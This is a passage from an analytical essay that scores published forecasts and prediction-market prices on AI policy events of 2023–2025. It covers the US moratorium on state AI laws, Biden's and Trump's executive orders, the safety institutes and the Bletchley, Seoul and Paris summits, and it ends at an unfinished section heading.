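The real-money exchanges used looser rules. Kalshi's contract covered any law regulating AI, "for example" by limiting how people can use it. An undated report by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, put the contract at 6%. The TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes something close to a limit on use, and the exchange evidently had to address whether it counted, because the rules for a Robinhood contract with nearly the same wording, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, include a note about the Act. The contract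 was still trading at one cent in December, seven months after Trump signed the Act, so the Act had clearly not settled it.

According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, a law could qualify for Polymarket's contract on a federal "AI safety bill" by restricting use, banning the release of certain models, limiting training or requiring human oversight. Struct counted 499 traders in the contract, which resolved to "no".

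Only one market seems to have covered something the Act plainly did. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 75% chance to restrictions on pornographic deepfakes before January 2027. Congress then passed such restrictions, but the probability fell to 45% by October, five months after the signing, when Manifold still showed the market as open. Only two more people had traded by then. The probability of new liability rules had also fallen, from 47% to 23%, so perhaps someone was betting against everything to do with Congress.

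On a plain reading, the answer to the deepfake question became "yes" on 19 May. That gives the April forecast a Brier score of 0.06 and a signed error of −0.25, the only negative error among the forecasts about Congress. The October price would score 0.30, but it is better evidence that the market was neglected than of what anyone believed.

| Forecast | Date of forecast or saved page | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Signed error |
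|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 (Hammond's break-even) | August 2023 | 67% | No | 0.444 | +0.67 |
| The same (Manifold) | December 2024 | 8% | No | 0.006 | +0.08 |
| New AI agency by the end of 2024 (Manifold) | September 2024 | 13% | No | 0.017 | +0.13 |
| US regulates AI development by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | September 2024 | 45% | No | 0.203 | +0.45 |
| US or California licences before 2026 (Manifold) | September 2024 | 24% | No | 0.058 | +0.24 |
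| The same | June 2025 | 21% | No | 0.044 | +0.21 |
| The same (Metaculus) | November 2024 | 14% | No | 0.020 | +0.14 |
| Restrictions on pornographic deepfakes (Manifold) | April 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 | −0.25 |
| Substantive federal AI law before 2026 (RAND) | 1 May 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 | +0.04 |
| The same | 17 July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.000 | +0.01 |

The RAND crowd has the best scores, but its task was also the easiest. It forecast at most eight months ahead, for a Congress whose majority had little interest in regulating AI, while a trader in September 2024 had to forecast without knowing who would be the next president.

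### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill carrying most of Trump's domestic agenda. With limited exceptions, the moratorium would bar state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the texts quoted by DLA Piper and Fortune (2025). The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. About 1,000 AI bills were in force or pending in states and localities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

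The Senate was a harder test because Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill. Such a bill can pass through "reconciliation" with a simple majority, rather than the 60 of 100 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. But under the Byrd rule its provisions have to concern the budget, and an official called the parliamentarian advises on which ones do. A ban on state AI laws looked like pure policy, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote it as a condition on $500 million of new federal money for broadband.

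Most people who commented in public expected the moratorium to fail. Vice President JD Vance did not think it would make the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*, and Senator John Cornyn agreed. The busiest market on the subject was Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), with 120,000 mana traded. One trader there told the "yes" buyers that they were in effect betting on the Senate ending the filibuster.

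That argument failed on 21 June, when the parliamentarian ruled that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes Jason Van Beek, a former senior Senate aide lobbying against the moratorium, as saying he was "shocked" by the ruling. Anyone who had bought "no" because of the Byrd rule now had good reason to sell, but selling would have left them worse off than holding.

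The moratorium failed because Republicans turned against it. With every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes could remove it. By 26 June, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly asked their leader to drop it, and two more Republican senators had expressed concerns. Obsolete reported that opponents still feared the leadership would restore the provision in a final amendment full of party priorities. Cruz and Blackburn then prepared a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and tried to protect state laws on child safety and people's likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* recounts, and on 1 July the Senate struck the moratorium 99 to 1.

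The large margin makes the result look more certain than it was. A Republican critic had been negotiating terms only days earlier, and a forecast of around 20% or 30% would have been sensible for most of June.

The public record doesn't show whether traders were anywhere near that, because the surviving prices are from after the vote, or very probably are. Manifold's market on a ten-year moratorium, which had 100 traders, shows 1% in a copy from July. Metaculus opened its question on 30 June, the day before the vote, and set its spot score for 4 July, the day Trump signed the bill without the moratorium. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June and shows 3%, unchanged over the previous month, so the page was probably saved well after the Senate acted.

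The prices would not have been comparable anyway, because the questions covered different moratoriums. Good Judgment Open's question counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal money. For Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, the creator required a penalty so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI.

| Version of the moratorium, if enacted | Good Judgment Open | Manifold's ten-year market |
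|---|---|---|
| House text: outright ban for ten years | Yes | Yes |
| Cruz's final text: ten years, as a condition of new broadband money | Yes | Probably no |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise: five years, same condition | Yes | Probably no |

When traders pressed the Manifold creator for a number, the creator said that $500 million per state or less would not count and that $40 billion per state might. Obsolete reports that until 26 June the text might have let the Commerce Department withhold a much larger $42.5 billion broadband fund from states that regulated AI. Split evenly among fifty states, that is $850 million each, which is between the creator's two figures. Under the revised text, a state would risk its share of the large fund only if it took some of the new money. A state that refused the new money would lose about $10 million on average.

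### Coding a block on regulation

Like the EU's Digital Omnibus, the moratorium would have been an AI law that held regulation back. If its passage counts as government action, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance on 1 June has a signed error of +0.30, the same as one who gave a 30% chance to a licensing law that never passed. Averaging the two errors would be misleading, because the forecaster on the licensing law expected more AI regulation than the country got, while the forecaster on the moratorium expected less.

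As with the Omnibus, it is better to reverse the question and ask whether states would stay free to enforce their AI laws. A positive error then has its usual meaning, so the moratorium can be grouped with the other questions about Congress. The forecast becomes 70%, the outcome becomes 1, and the signed error becomes −0.30. The Brier score is 0.09 either way.

The reversal works only for a bare moratorium. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* covers any law that explicitly overrides state AI rules, even one that replaces them with federal rules. Such a law might leave the country with more regulation or less, so the market's price belongs in neither column.

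That market also provides the closest available forecast for the second attempt. On 20 November 2025 congressional Republicans began trying to insert pre-emption into the annual defence bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). A copy of the Manifold page dated 24 November shows 38%, with six traders. But the copy lacks a clarification that the market's creator added on 19 November, so the 38% figure probably dates from before the attempt began.

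The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. By March 2026 Manifold's probability of a pre-emption law had fallen to 24%, from 38% in mid-November. The shorter time left to pass a law is enough to explain most of that fall. If 38% was right and the chance of passage was the same each month, the probability would have dropped to about 29% by mid-March. Congress's second failure in six months therefore seems to have lowered it by only about five points among the market's 13 traders.

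## Executive orders, safety institutes and summits

Presidents and ministers can act on AI without a vote, and they often announce decisions only days before carrying them out. Between 2023 and 2025 they signed and revoked executive orders, opened national institutes to test AI models and met at three international summits. Forecasters could read SB 1047 months before Newsom decided on it, but they rarely got that much warning of an executive decision. For most of the decisions below, no one seems to have published a probability beforehand.

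### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the first summit. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training run and share their safety test results. California later put the same threshold in SB 1047. Biden's order also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had finished more than a hundred of them, all on schedule, though that is the government's own account.

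No surviving question covers whether Biden would sign such an order. The closest is the Manifold market on whether large training runs would be legally restricted before 2025, which its creator wrote in response to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. An executive order could count as a "yes" if it defined a large training run with a numerical threshold and restricted such runs, for example by requiring permits. Biden's order set a threshold but didn't restrict runs, because companies had to report them but didn't need permission.

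The market, which had 80 traders, resolved to "no". One trader had put the chance of "yes" at 15–20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.02 to 0.04. That is a good forecast, but the resolution alone doesn't show that the US government imposed its first reporting duties on the largest models during the period the question covered.

Biden's executive order gave a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 270 days to write guidelines for "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its faults. The deadline was 26 July 2024. On Manifold's *In which quarter will NIST publish AI "red team" standards?*, which opened just after the signing, five traders put 59% on dates before July 2024, including 4% on a quarter that had ended before Biden signed. If NIST used all its time and met the deadline, the right answer was the third quarter of 2024. Traders gave that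 10%, and could have improved their forecast a good deal by reading the order.

In another small market, Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2*, seven traders gave an 11% chance that courts would reject the requirement to report large computing clusters. The bigger threat to the order was that the next president could revoke it unilaterally.

### The revocation

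President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Forecasters anticipated this more clearly than any other executive decision of the period, because the Republican Party had promised it in July 2024. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order* collects dated predictions from the following months. Three days after the election, Samuel Hammond wrote that Trump would likely repeal the order on his first day. In mid-December another commentator, Oliver Roberts, predicted that the repeal would come in January.

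Hammond's prediction that Trump would revoke Biden's AI executive order depended only on whether Trump would keep a promise that was easy to keep, whereas his losing bet on major AI legislation had depended on how 535 legislators would respond to an event that hadn't happened yet. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) described the revocation the next day as a campaign promise kept.

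The best numerical forecast comes from Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024). It opened on 19 January 2024 and covered any revocation or material amendment before November 2028. Its 31 forecasters ended at 88.5%, for a Brier score of 0.013. Revoking an order removes regulation, so the signed error has to be reversed, as with the moratorium in Congress. The forecasters gave Biden's order an 11.5% chance of surviving unchanged, and it didn't survive, so the signed error is +0.12.

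But 88.5% was arguably too low by then. Suppose that in January 2024 each party had an even chance of winning the election, a Republican president had a 95% chance of revoking the order, and a Democrat had a 40% chance of materially amending it. The right forecast when the question opened would have been about 68%. Once Trump had won, it would have risen to 95%, and he had almost four years of the question's term in which to act. Perhaps some forecasters never updated their forecasts. The crowd's opening forecast would be a better test, because it depended on foreseeing both the election and the repeal, but it is no longer available.

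Traders could also bet real money on Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024), which opened four days after the election and paid out if Trump repealed or modified the order before 1 May 2025. They exchanged $38,220 on it, about 7% of what Polymarket's traders had exchanged on SB 1047. The public record doesn't include the price before the inauguration, which would show how confident traders were about the timing.

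Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) was about whether the reporting duties for AI developers would still be in place at the end of 2025. In a version that opened and closed on 1 November 2025, 106 forecasters, including automated programs, put the probability at 15%. The longer-running original stood at 5%. The duties came from an order that Trump had revoked nine months earlier, so neither forecast required much foresight. On a plain reading the outcome was "no", which gives the forecasts Brier scores of 0.023 and 0.003 and signed errors of +0.15 and +0.05.

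On Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 31 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would find before 2026 that someone had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Metaculus annulled the question, most likely because the revocation had removed the reporting system such a finding would have relied on. The forecast therefore did not affect anyone's score, but if Metaculus had ruled "no", its Brier score would have been 0.81.

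The annulment hides the mistake of assuming that a rule will last long enough for the next event to depend on it.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice failed to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over those laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and it exempts laws on child safety, data centre permits and government purchasing. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), it also commits the administration to working with Congress on a national standard.

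One published forecast came close. About two months earlier, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. According to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, the forecast rested on the view that the desire for federal pre-emption had survived its 99–1 defeat in the Senate, so the administration would turn to executive action. This was good political judgment, since it would have been easy to conclude that the defeat had ended the idea.

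The prediction gave no probability and combined two events of very different likelihood. If the order had a 60% chance of being issued, and the Supreme Court then had a 5% chance of ruling against it within a year, the chance of both was 3%. The State of AI Report counts the order as a partial success, but acknowledges that the order challenges state laws in court rather than banning them, and that lawsuits rarely finish within twelve months.

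Traders seem to have scored the prediction more generously. Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on how the State of AI Report would grade its own prediction, stood at 82% after the signing, with 34 traders. One apparently automated trader bought "yes" at 81% and gave the signing as a reason. A Supreme Court ruling that soon was very unlikely, so the price makes sense only as a bet on lenient grading. Manifold's title had also shortened the prediction to "an unconstitutional executive order", omitting the Supreme Court.

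The Manifold market on federal pre-emption by January 2027 didn't let traders bet on the order either. On 19 November, three weeks before the president issued it, the market's creator ruled that an executive order would not count because it isn't a law. The ruling follows from the market's wording.

Trump announced on 8 December that he would sign the executive order (LexisNexis, 2025), and he signed it three days later. A market opened between those dates would have tested little beyond whether he would follow through. No probability from before the announcement is known.

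### The founding of the safety institutes

The UK and the US announced the first two national AI safety institutes in the days around the Bletchley Park summit of 1–2 November 2023. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented the British institute in a speech before the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists both announcements among the summit's results and describes the institutes as the start of a planned global network.

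No known question from before the announcements covered either institute. Question writers asked about new regulators instead. The US institute wasn't a regulator, since its staff tested models that companies shared with them and wrote voluntary guidance. Manifold's market on a new AI agency therefore resolved to "no" even though the US government created a new AI body.

Later institutes were easier to foresee. By the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for their own, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Canada's April budget had already set aside $50 million for its institute. Eight traders bet on Manifold's *Will Canada have an AI Safety Institute before the end of 2025?*, which resolved to "yes". A forecast of 90% or more is justified once a country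 has funded and announced an institute, but the market's price before the launch is not on record.

### A change of name and three different rulings

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not close the US institute, although some people had expected it to. Robert Cousineau, who traded on the subject, at first thought that the order had established the institute and that revoking it would close the institute too. In *Robert Cousineau's Shortform*, he then added that the link was looser than he had believed and that he had sold his shares at a modest profit. He half expected Trump to reorganise and rebrand the institute, with more emphasis on national AI progress and military uses.

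On 20 February 2025, a day after reports by Axios and Bloomberg, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the US AI Safety Institute seemed "effectively done for". In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept voluntary agreements with developers and continued testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), it was also given the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

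Cousineau's second guess was therefore the best forecast of what happened, though he had little confidence in it and gave no probability. The markets were on whether the institute would close, and the answer depended on who was judging.

| Manifold market | Traders | Treatment of the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US institute's shutdown be announced in 2025? | 65 | The same body, restructured, so "no" |
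| Will it cease to exist under Trump? | 11 | The old body is gone, so "yes" |
| Will it get more money for fiscal year 2026? | 14 | CAISI is the successor, so its funding counts |

On Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?*, one trader asked for a "yes" because the institute's leadership had left and another body, CAISI, had replaced it. The reply was "OK, sure", and the market resolved on 12 June. Another trader objected that the Commerce Department had described CAISI as a transformed version of the institute. The creator had earlier cared about whether the institute would keep working to reduce extreme risks, a sensible question that the criteria didn't cover.

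The larger market, Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, took longer to resolve. It still showed 48% in a copy saved after the institute was renamed, when 38 people had traded. By then little about the administration's plans was in doubt, so the 48% mostly reflected uncertainty about how the market would be resolved. More than four-fifths of the trading came after that copy was saved. A moderator resolved the market to "no" in January 2026, citing CAISI's similar work, and one trader complained that the new body was not about safety. The market's creator had already reworded the question once, from whether Trump would shut the institute to whether anyone would announce a shutdown, to avoid an argument about who was responsible.

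Traders gave the institute a 52% chance of surviving. The moderator ruled that it survived, which makes the signed error −0.48. If the renaming is instead counted as the end of the institute, the error is +0.52. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.23 to 0.27, but the same forecast goes from under-prediction to over-prediction, so it is probably best to leave this forecast out of any average.

The UK renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. No known prediction market covered whether it would be closed or renamed.

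According to Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase*, Biden had asked for $50 million for the institute and Congress had so far given it $10 million. An early copy of the market, with nine traders, shows a 34% chance of an increase for fiscal year 2026. A later copy, from after the institute was renamed CAISI, shows 26%. Between the two, Trump had requested $325 million less for NIST, the institute's parent agency. One participant thought the cuts fell on environmental work and expected CAISI's funding to stay about the same. The 26% forecast would score 0.07 if there was no increase and 0.55 if there was one.

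### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Before the Bletchley summit, the main question about attendance was whether China would come. Sunak had invited it, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported in October that China had accepted but might still withdraw at the last minute, especially after the US tightened its controls on AI technology. China came and signed the joint declaration. "Uncertain" can't be scored as a forecast, just as "in jeopardy" couldn't be for the EU AI Act, but when a country has accepted an invitation to a summit, the forecast that it will attend should usually be around 90%.

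Metaculus did ask about results, in a series of questions it began on 10 October 2023 with the Effective Institutions Project, which studies how influential institutions make decisions (Metaculus, *Effective Institutions Project*, 2023). One of them, Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, was about whether participants would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance AI safety. It drew 43 forecasters and resolved to "no".

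That is a strict judgement of the Bletchley summit, where two governments announced institutes and 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, spoke of "concrete steps forward" in the UK Government's closing statement, and the Carnegie Endowment called the progress a major diplomatic achievement. Hosts usually praise their own summits, and a declaration that imposes no duties may well not count as meaningful. But a forecaster who correctly predicted everything the summit would produce could still have got the question wrong. The crowd's probability hasn't survived, and even if it had, it would mostly show what forecasters thought Metaculus meant by "meaningful".

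Nobody seems to have forecast the hosts of the next summits. Britain announced at the opening session that South Korea would host one in six months and France would host another in a year, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. South Korea's summit was only about three weeks late, but France's slipped from November 2024 to February 2025. A forecaster who trusted the first announcement would have correctly predicted that France would host but missed the date by three months. People made similar errors about when the EU would publish the AI Act and the Code of Practice.

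Although forecasters paid little attention to the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent there to link their safety institutes in a network. Leading AI companies also promised to test models before release and, in extreme cases, to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe. The UK Government presented these pledges as building on earlier ones, including the G7's code of conduct. Soder and Prović point out that the pledges came with no oversight and little detail on how to carry them out.

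Whether companies would keep such promises was a good forecasting question, because they had to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. There is no known market on it. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, written afterwards, the prominent forecaster Peter Wildeford praises new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and asks where those of the French company Mistral were. A forecaster would have done well by predicting that most of the large American developers would publish something and that at least one signatory wouldn't.

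### Paris

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the US and the UK did not. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* stresses that the two had very different reasons. The American reasons were less surprising. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to argue for growth over safety rules.

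The British refusal was much harder to predict. The UK had started the summit series and persuaded China to sign in 2023. A forecaster going by Bletchley and Seoul alone would have put the probability of a British signature well over 90%. No known question covered who would sign, so there is no way to tell whether anyone did better.

The only surviving forecast comes from Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety*, where ten traders put the chance that the summit would weaken safety commitments at 56%, after only 183 mana of trading. The market's creator argued that France had chosen advisers hostile to regulation aimed at extreme risks, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In another comment, a user claimed inside knowledge that organisers had invited very few people concerned with safety and had kept the subject out of the summit's publicity.

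These traders judged the mood correctly. Wildeford reports that organisers moved an international scientific report on AI risks to a side event and otherwise ignored it. It is less clear whether the summit met the market's formal criteria. The market would resolve to "yes" if participants cancelled or refused at least as many commitments and proposals as they newly made. Resolving it would require deciding whether the American and British refusals counted as one proposal denied or two, and whether company policies published in the weeks before counted as part of the summit. The 56% forecast scores 0.19 if the answer is "yes" and 0.31 if it is "no".

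One trader complained early on that counting commitments is a poor way to measure safety. The market's creator replied that the aim was to capture the general trend. A question on whether the US would sign the final declaration would have captured much of that trend, and anyone could have checked the answer quickly.

### The G7 code

The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day that Biden signed his order. Companies that follow it assess risks, publish reports on their systems and put suitable safeguards in place. Six weeks later, Metaculus opened RyanBeck's (2023) question, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, on how many developers would express before 2025 an intent to abide by the code. It counted only the developers that had published safety policies before Bletchley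 at the British government's request, as described in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

The question closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved the next day. The option "one" resolved as "yes", and "four" and "five" resolved as "no". This means that only one developer qualified if the options were exact counts, or one to three if they were minimum counts. Either number is small, given that all of these companies had just published safety policies and several had welcomed the code.

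The count depended largely on the phrase "intent to abide". Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* stated that the company supports the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which "will inform" how Anthropic develops and deploys models. This falls short of a promise, because a company can let a document inform its work and still depart from it. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* went further, stating that the code "commits us" to upholding the highest standards. Inflection may well be the one developer that counted, although it too never quite promised to follow the code's provisions.

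Fifteen people forecast on the question over more than a year, but their probabilities are no longer available, so their forecasts can't be scored. The question was also about what companies did about a code, and governments had finished their part before it opened. A low count is therefore little evidence of whether forecasters expected too much of governments. It does show how far a company could go in praising a voluntary code without accepting it.

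### Decisions that nobody forecast

| Event | Date | Forecast known from before it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak announces the UK institute | October 2023 | None |
| Biden signs his order | October 2023 | None |
| The US announces its institute | November 2023 | None |
| China signs at Bletchley | November 2023 | In words only: attendance "uncertain" |
| South Korea and France become the next hosts | November 2023 | None |
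| Governments agree on a network of institutes in Seoul | May 2024 | None |
| Trump revokes Biden's order | January 2025 | 88.5% (Metaculus) |
| The US and the UK decline to sign in Paris | February 2025 | None |
| The UK renames its institute | February 2025 | None |
| The US renames its institute | June 2025 | In words only: "reorganize and rebrand" |
| Trump signs an order against state AI laws | December 2025 | In words only, with no probability |

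Only one of the eleven events has a surviving probability forecast from before it happened, and a political party had promised that event in writing six months earlier. Small prediction markets on some of the others may have existed and since disappeared, but none drew enough interest to leave a record.

Short notice explains part of this, but not the Paris declaration or the Seoul network, since both summits had been scheduled months ahead. Question writers were probably more interested in dramatic possibilities such as licences, treaties and new regulators than in the modest steps governments usually take. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance to a new international organisation for AI safety with at least three G7 members before 2029. The network of institutes had been meeting for almost a year by then and included more than three G7 members, but the question was still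 open, so the network evidently didn't meet its criteria.

*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* argues for more explicit forecasts on near-term questions, because they would force people to think harder about the politics of AI regulation and expose their blind spots. The table supports this argument. Anyone who had to estimate the probability that Britain would sign the Paris summit statement would have had to consider what the British government wanted from Washington that month.

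The seven events without any forecast do not count as under-predictions. If people had written more questions about executive decisions, they would also have asked about many orders, institutes and signatures that never came, and some forecasts on those questions would have been too high.

Two open questions from 2025 allow a rough comparison of how forecasters treated executive action and legislation. On 18 August, Metaculus (2025) listed a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 5% chance of a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. Spread evenly over the time remaining, each is about 1% a month, even though a president or an agency, as well as Congress, could settle the first question. Safety checks are a more demanding requirement than a bill on AI regulation, so the match may be a coincidence,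 but it gives no sign that forecasters thought the executive much more likely to regulate.

By 1 November the 35% had fallen to 25%. The passing of ten weeks should have lowered it by only about two points.

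## What experts and professional forecasters predicted

Most of the forecasts so far came from sites and markets that anyone could join. A few organisations instead selected forecasters who knew AI or government well or had a good forecasting record, hoping they would do better than an open crowd. Individual experts had mixed results. Zenner's 50% forecast on the EU AI Act scored the same as chance, while Ball's 75% on SB 53 scored better than the market price. Groups of experts should be more consistent, but very few have put probabilities on AI policy, and many of the events they forecast are still undecided.

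### The AI Pathways workshop

The best set of expert forecasts to score comes from AI Pathways, a workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in spring 2023. About 20 technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters worked in mixed teams, and an average of five or six people answered each question. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) presented the results on 16 May, the day Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate.

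The published figures are medians. The median of five answers is the third highest, so a forecast of 15% could come from a group in which two people said 60%. Aldred describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little more information or discussion might have changed them.

The table lists the workshop's forecasts about governments and politicians whose dates have passed. The outcomes are plain readings of the public record.

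| Forecast from spring 2023 | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires developers to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes | 0.723 | −0.85 |
| The US limits the computing power used in training by 2025 | 10% | No | 0.010 | +0.10 |
| The US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.007 | +0.09 |
| The Chinese president does so | 5% | No | 0.003 | +0.05 |
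| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.160 | +0.40 |

Only the first two rows are about government action, because a president can take a public stance without making any rule. In the September 2024 debate, Kamala Harris said in passing that America should win the race on AI, and Donald Trump didn't address the subject.

The 15% forecast for a reporting requirement has a worse Brier score than any site, market or named expert in the earlier tables. Biden's order imposed that requirement less than six months after Aldred published the forecast. The participants may have assumed that it would take an act of Congress, but Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from companies.

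The workshop gave a 10% chance of a government limit on the size of training runs by 2025 and a 15% chance of a reporting requirement by 2026. A government has to know about training runs to limit their size, so a limit would almost certainly come with a reporting requirement. That left at most five percentage points for reporting without a limit, which is what happened. Five points seems far too low for a much milder policy. Different teams of five or six people probably answered the two questions, and they may not have compared their answers.

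"By 2026" normally means at any time before then, so "yes" is the more natural ruling. But if the question was about the rules in force on 1 January 2026, the answer is "no", because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and no federal reporting duty existed on that day. The 15% would then be a good forecast, and its Brier score would fall to 0.02. The published version of the question is only a few words long, whereas the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on federal AI law included an explanation of how its staff would rule in situations that the criteria hadn't foreseen.

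Participants expected accidents to drive regulation. They put the chance of a US limit on training by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. According to Metaculus, they argued repeatedly that such an event could win support for policies that were then too radical to discuss. Hammond made much the same argument for his bet on Congress. The 30% forecast can be scored only if the catastrophe happened, which is hard to judge from the definition. It required a disaster that led a senior minister or leader from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, perhaps because ministers express concern easily. No disaster preceded the reporting duty.

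The forecasts about AI companies are even harder to score. Participants gave Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing AI racing by 2025. They gave Eric Schmidt, Jeff Dean and Yann LeCun about 10% each. A regretful remark in an interview might count as public opposition, or only a formal statement might. The 25% forecasts score 0.06 if the answer is "no" and 0.56 if it is "yes".

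Workshop participants also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI laboratories would jointly commit, before 2027, to constrain the development or deployment of their models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to stop developing a model in extreme cases if they couldn't make it safe. A lenient judge would count that as a "yes", but aStrict reading could object that the pledge was conditional and arranged by governments, and that the companies had not agreed among themselves to slow down. Because the forecast was 50%, its Brier score is 0.25 whichever way the question is resolved.

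Three of the workshop's other policy forecasts have a deadline of 1 January 2027. Participants gave a 15% chance to limits on computing capacity and 7% to "API restrictions", which would stop AI agents from calling their own underlying models to improve themselves. They gave 5% to API restrictions combined with a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models. No such rule is known as of early December 2026.

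If the year ends without one, the workshop will have five resolved forecasts on US policy. Their probabilities add up to 0.52 expected government actions. One action happened, the reporting duty, so the average signed error would be −0.10 and the average Brier score 0.15. That duty lasted less than fifteen months, and if the question about it counts as a "no", those figures become +0.10 and 0.01. The group therefore expected too little government action if the duty counts, and too much if it doesn't.

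Under the more natural ruling, the workshop underestimated the government's appetite for regulation. This is slightly surprising, because the Future of Life Institute, which helped to run the workshop, was campaigning for a pause in AI development.

### Predictions graded by their authors

The State of AI Report publishes predictions for the following year and later grades them. One 2025 prediction was that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The report has explained in a note how it will grade this prediction.

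A full hit requires the Supreme Court to rule against the order or its main applications. Lower-court rulings would support a partial grade. If the government wins its lawsuits, or they don't reach the Supreme Court in time, the prediction is a miss, and the authors promise to explain why. This is more candid than most published predictions, but they wrote these rules after Trump had signed an order.

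Partial credit can greatly improve a forecaster's record. Suppose again that the order had a 60% chance and that the Supreme Court then had a 5% chance of striking it down within a year. A grader who requires both events would give a full mark 3% of the time. A grader who gives half a mark for the order alone would give 0.315 marks on average (0.03 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5). Ten such predictions would earn an average of about three marks out of ten with partial credit and 0.3 without it.

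The authors also choose and write the predictions, so they are judging their own work in every doubtful case, whereas Metaculus administrators mostly rule on other people's forecasts.

No Supreme Court ruling against the order is known from the twelve months the prediction covered, so the prediction was wrong as strictly worded. It gave no probability, so the size of the error can't be measured. If the authors thought the whole prediction more likely than not, the Brier score is above 0.25. If they meant it as a bold guess with a 10% chance, the score is 0.01, which is a small error.

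In the first half of the prediction, the president attacks state AI laws, and in the second, a court defends them. Someone could make this prediction while expecting a lot of AI regulation or very little, so even a probability wouldn't show which the authors expected.

### The expert panel's open question

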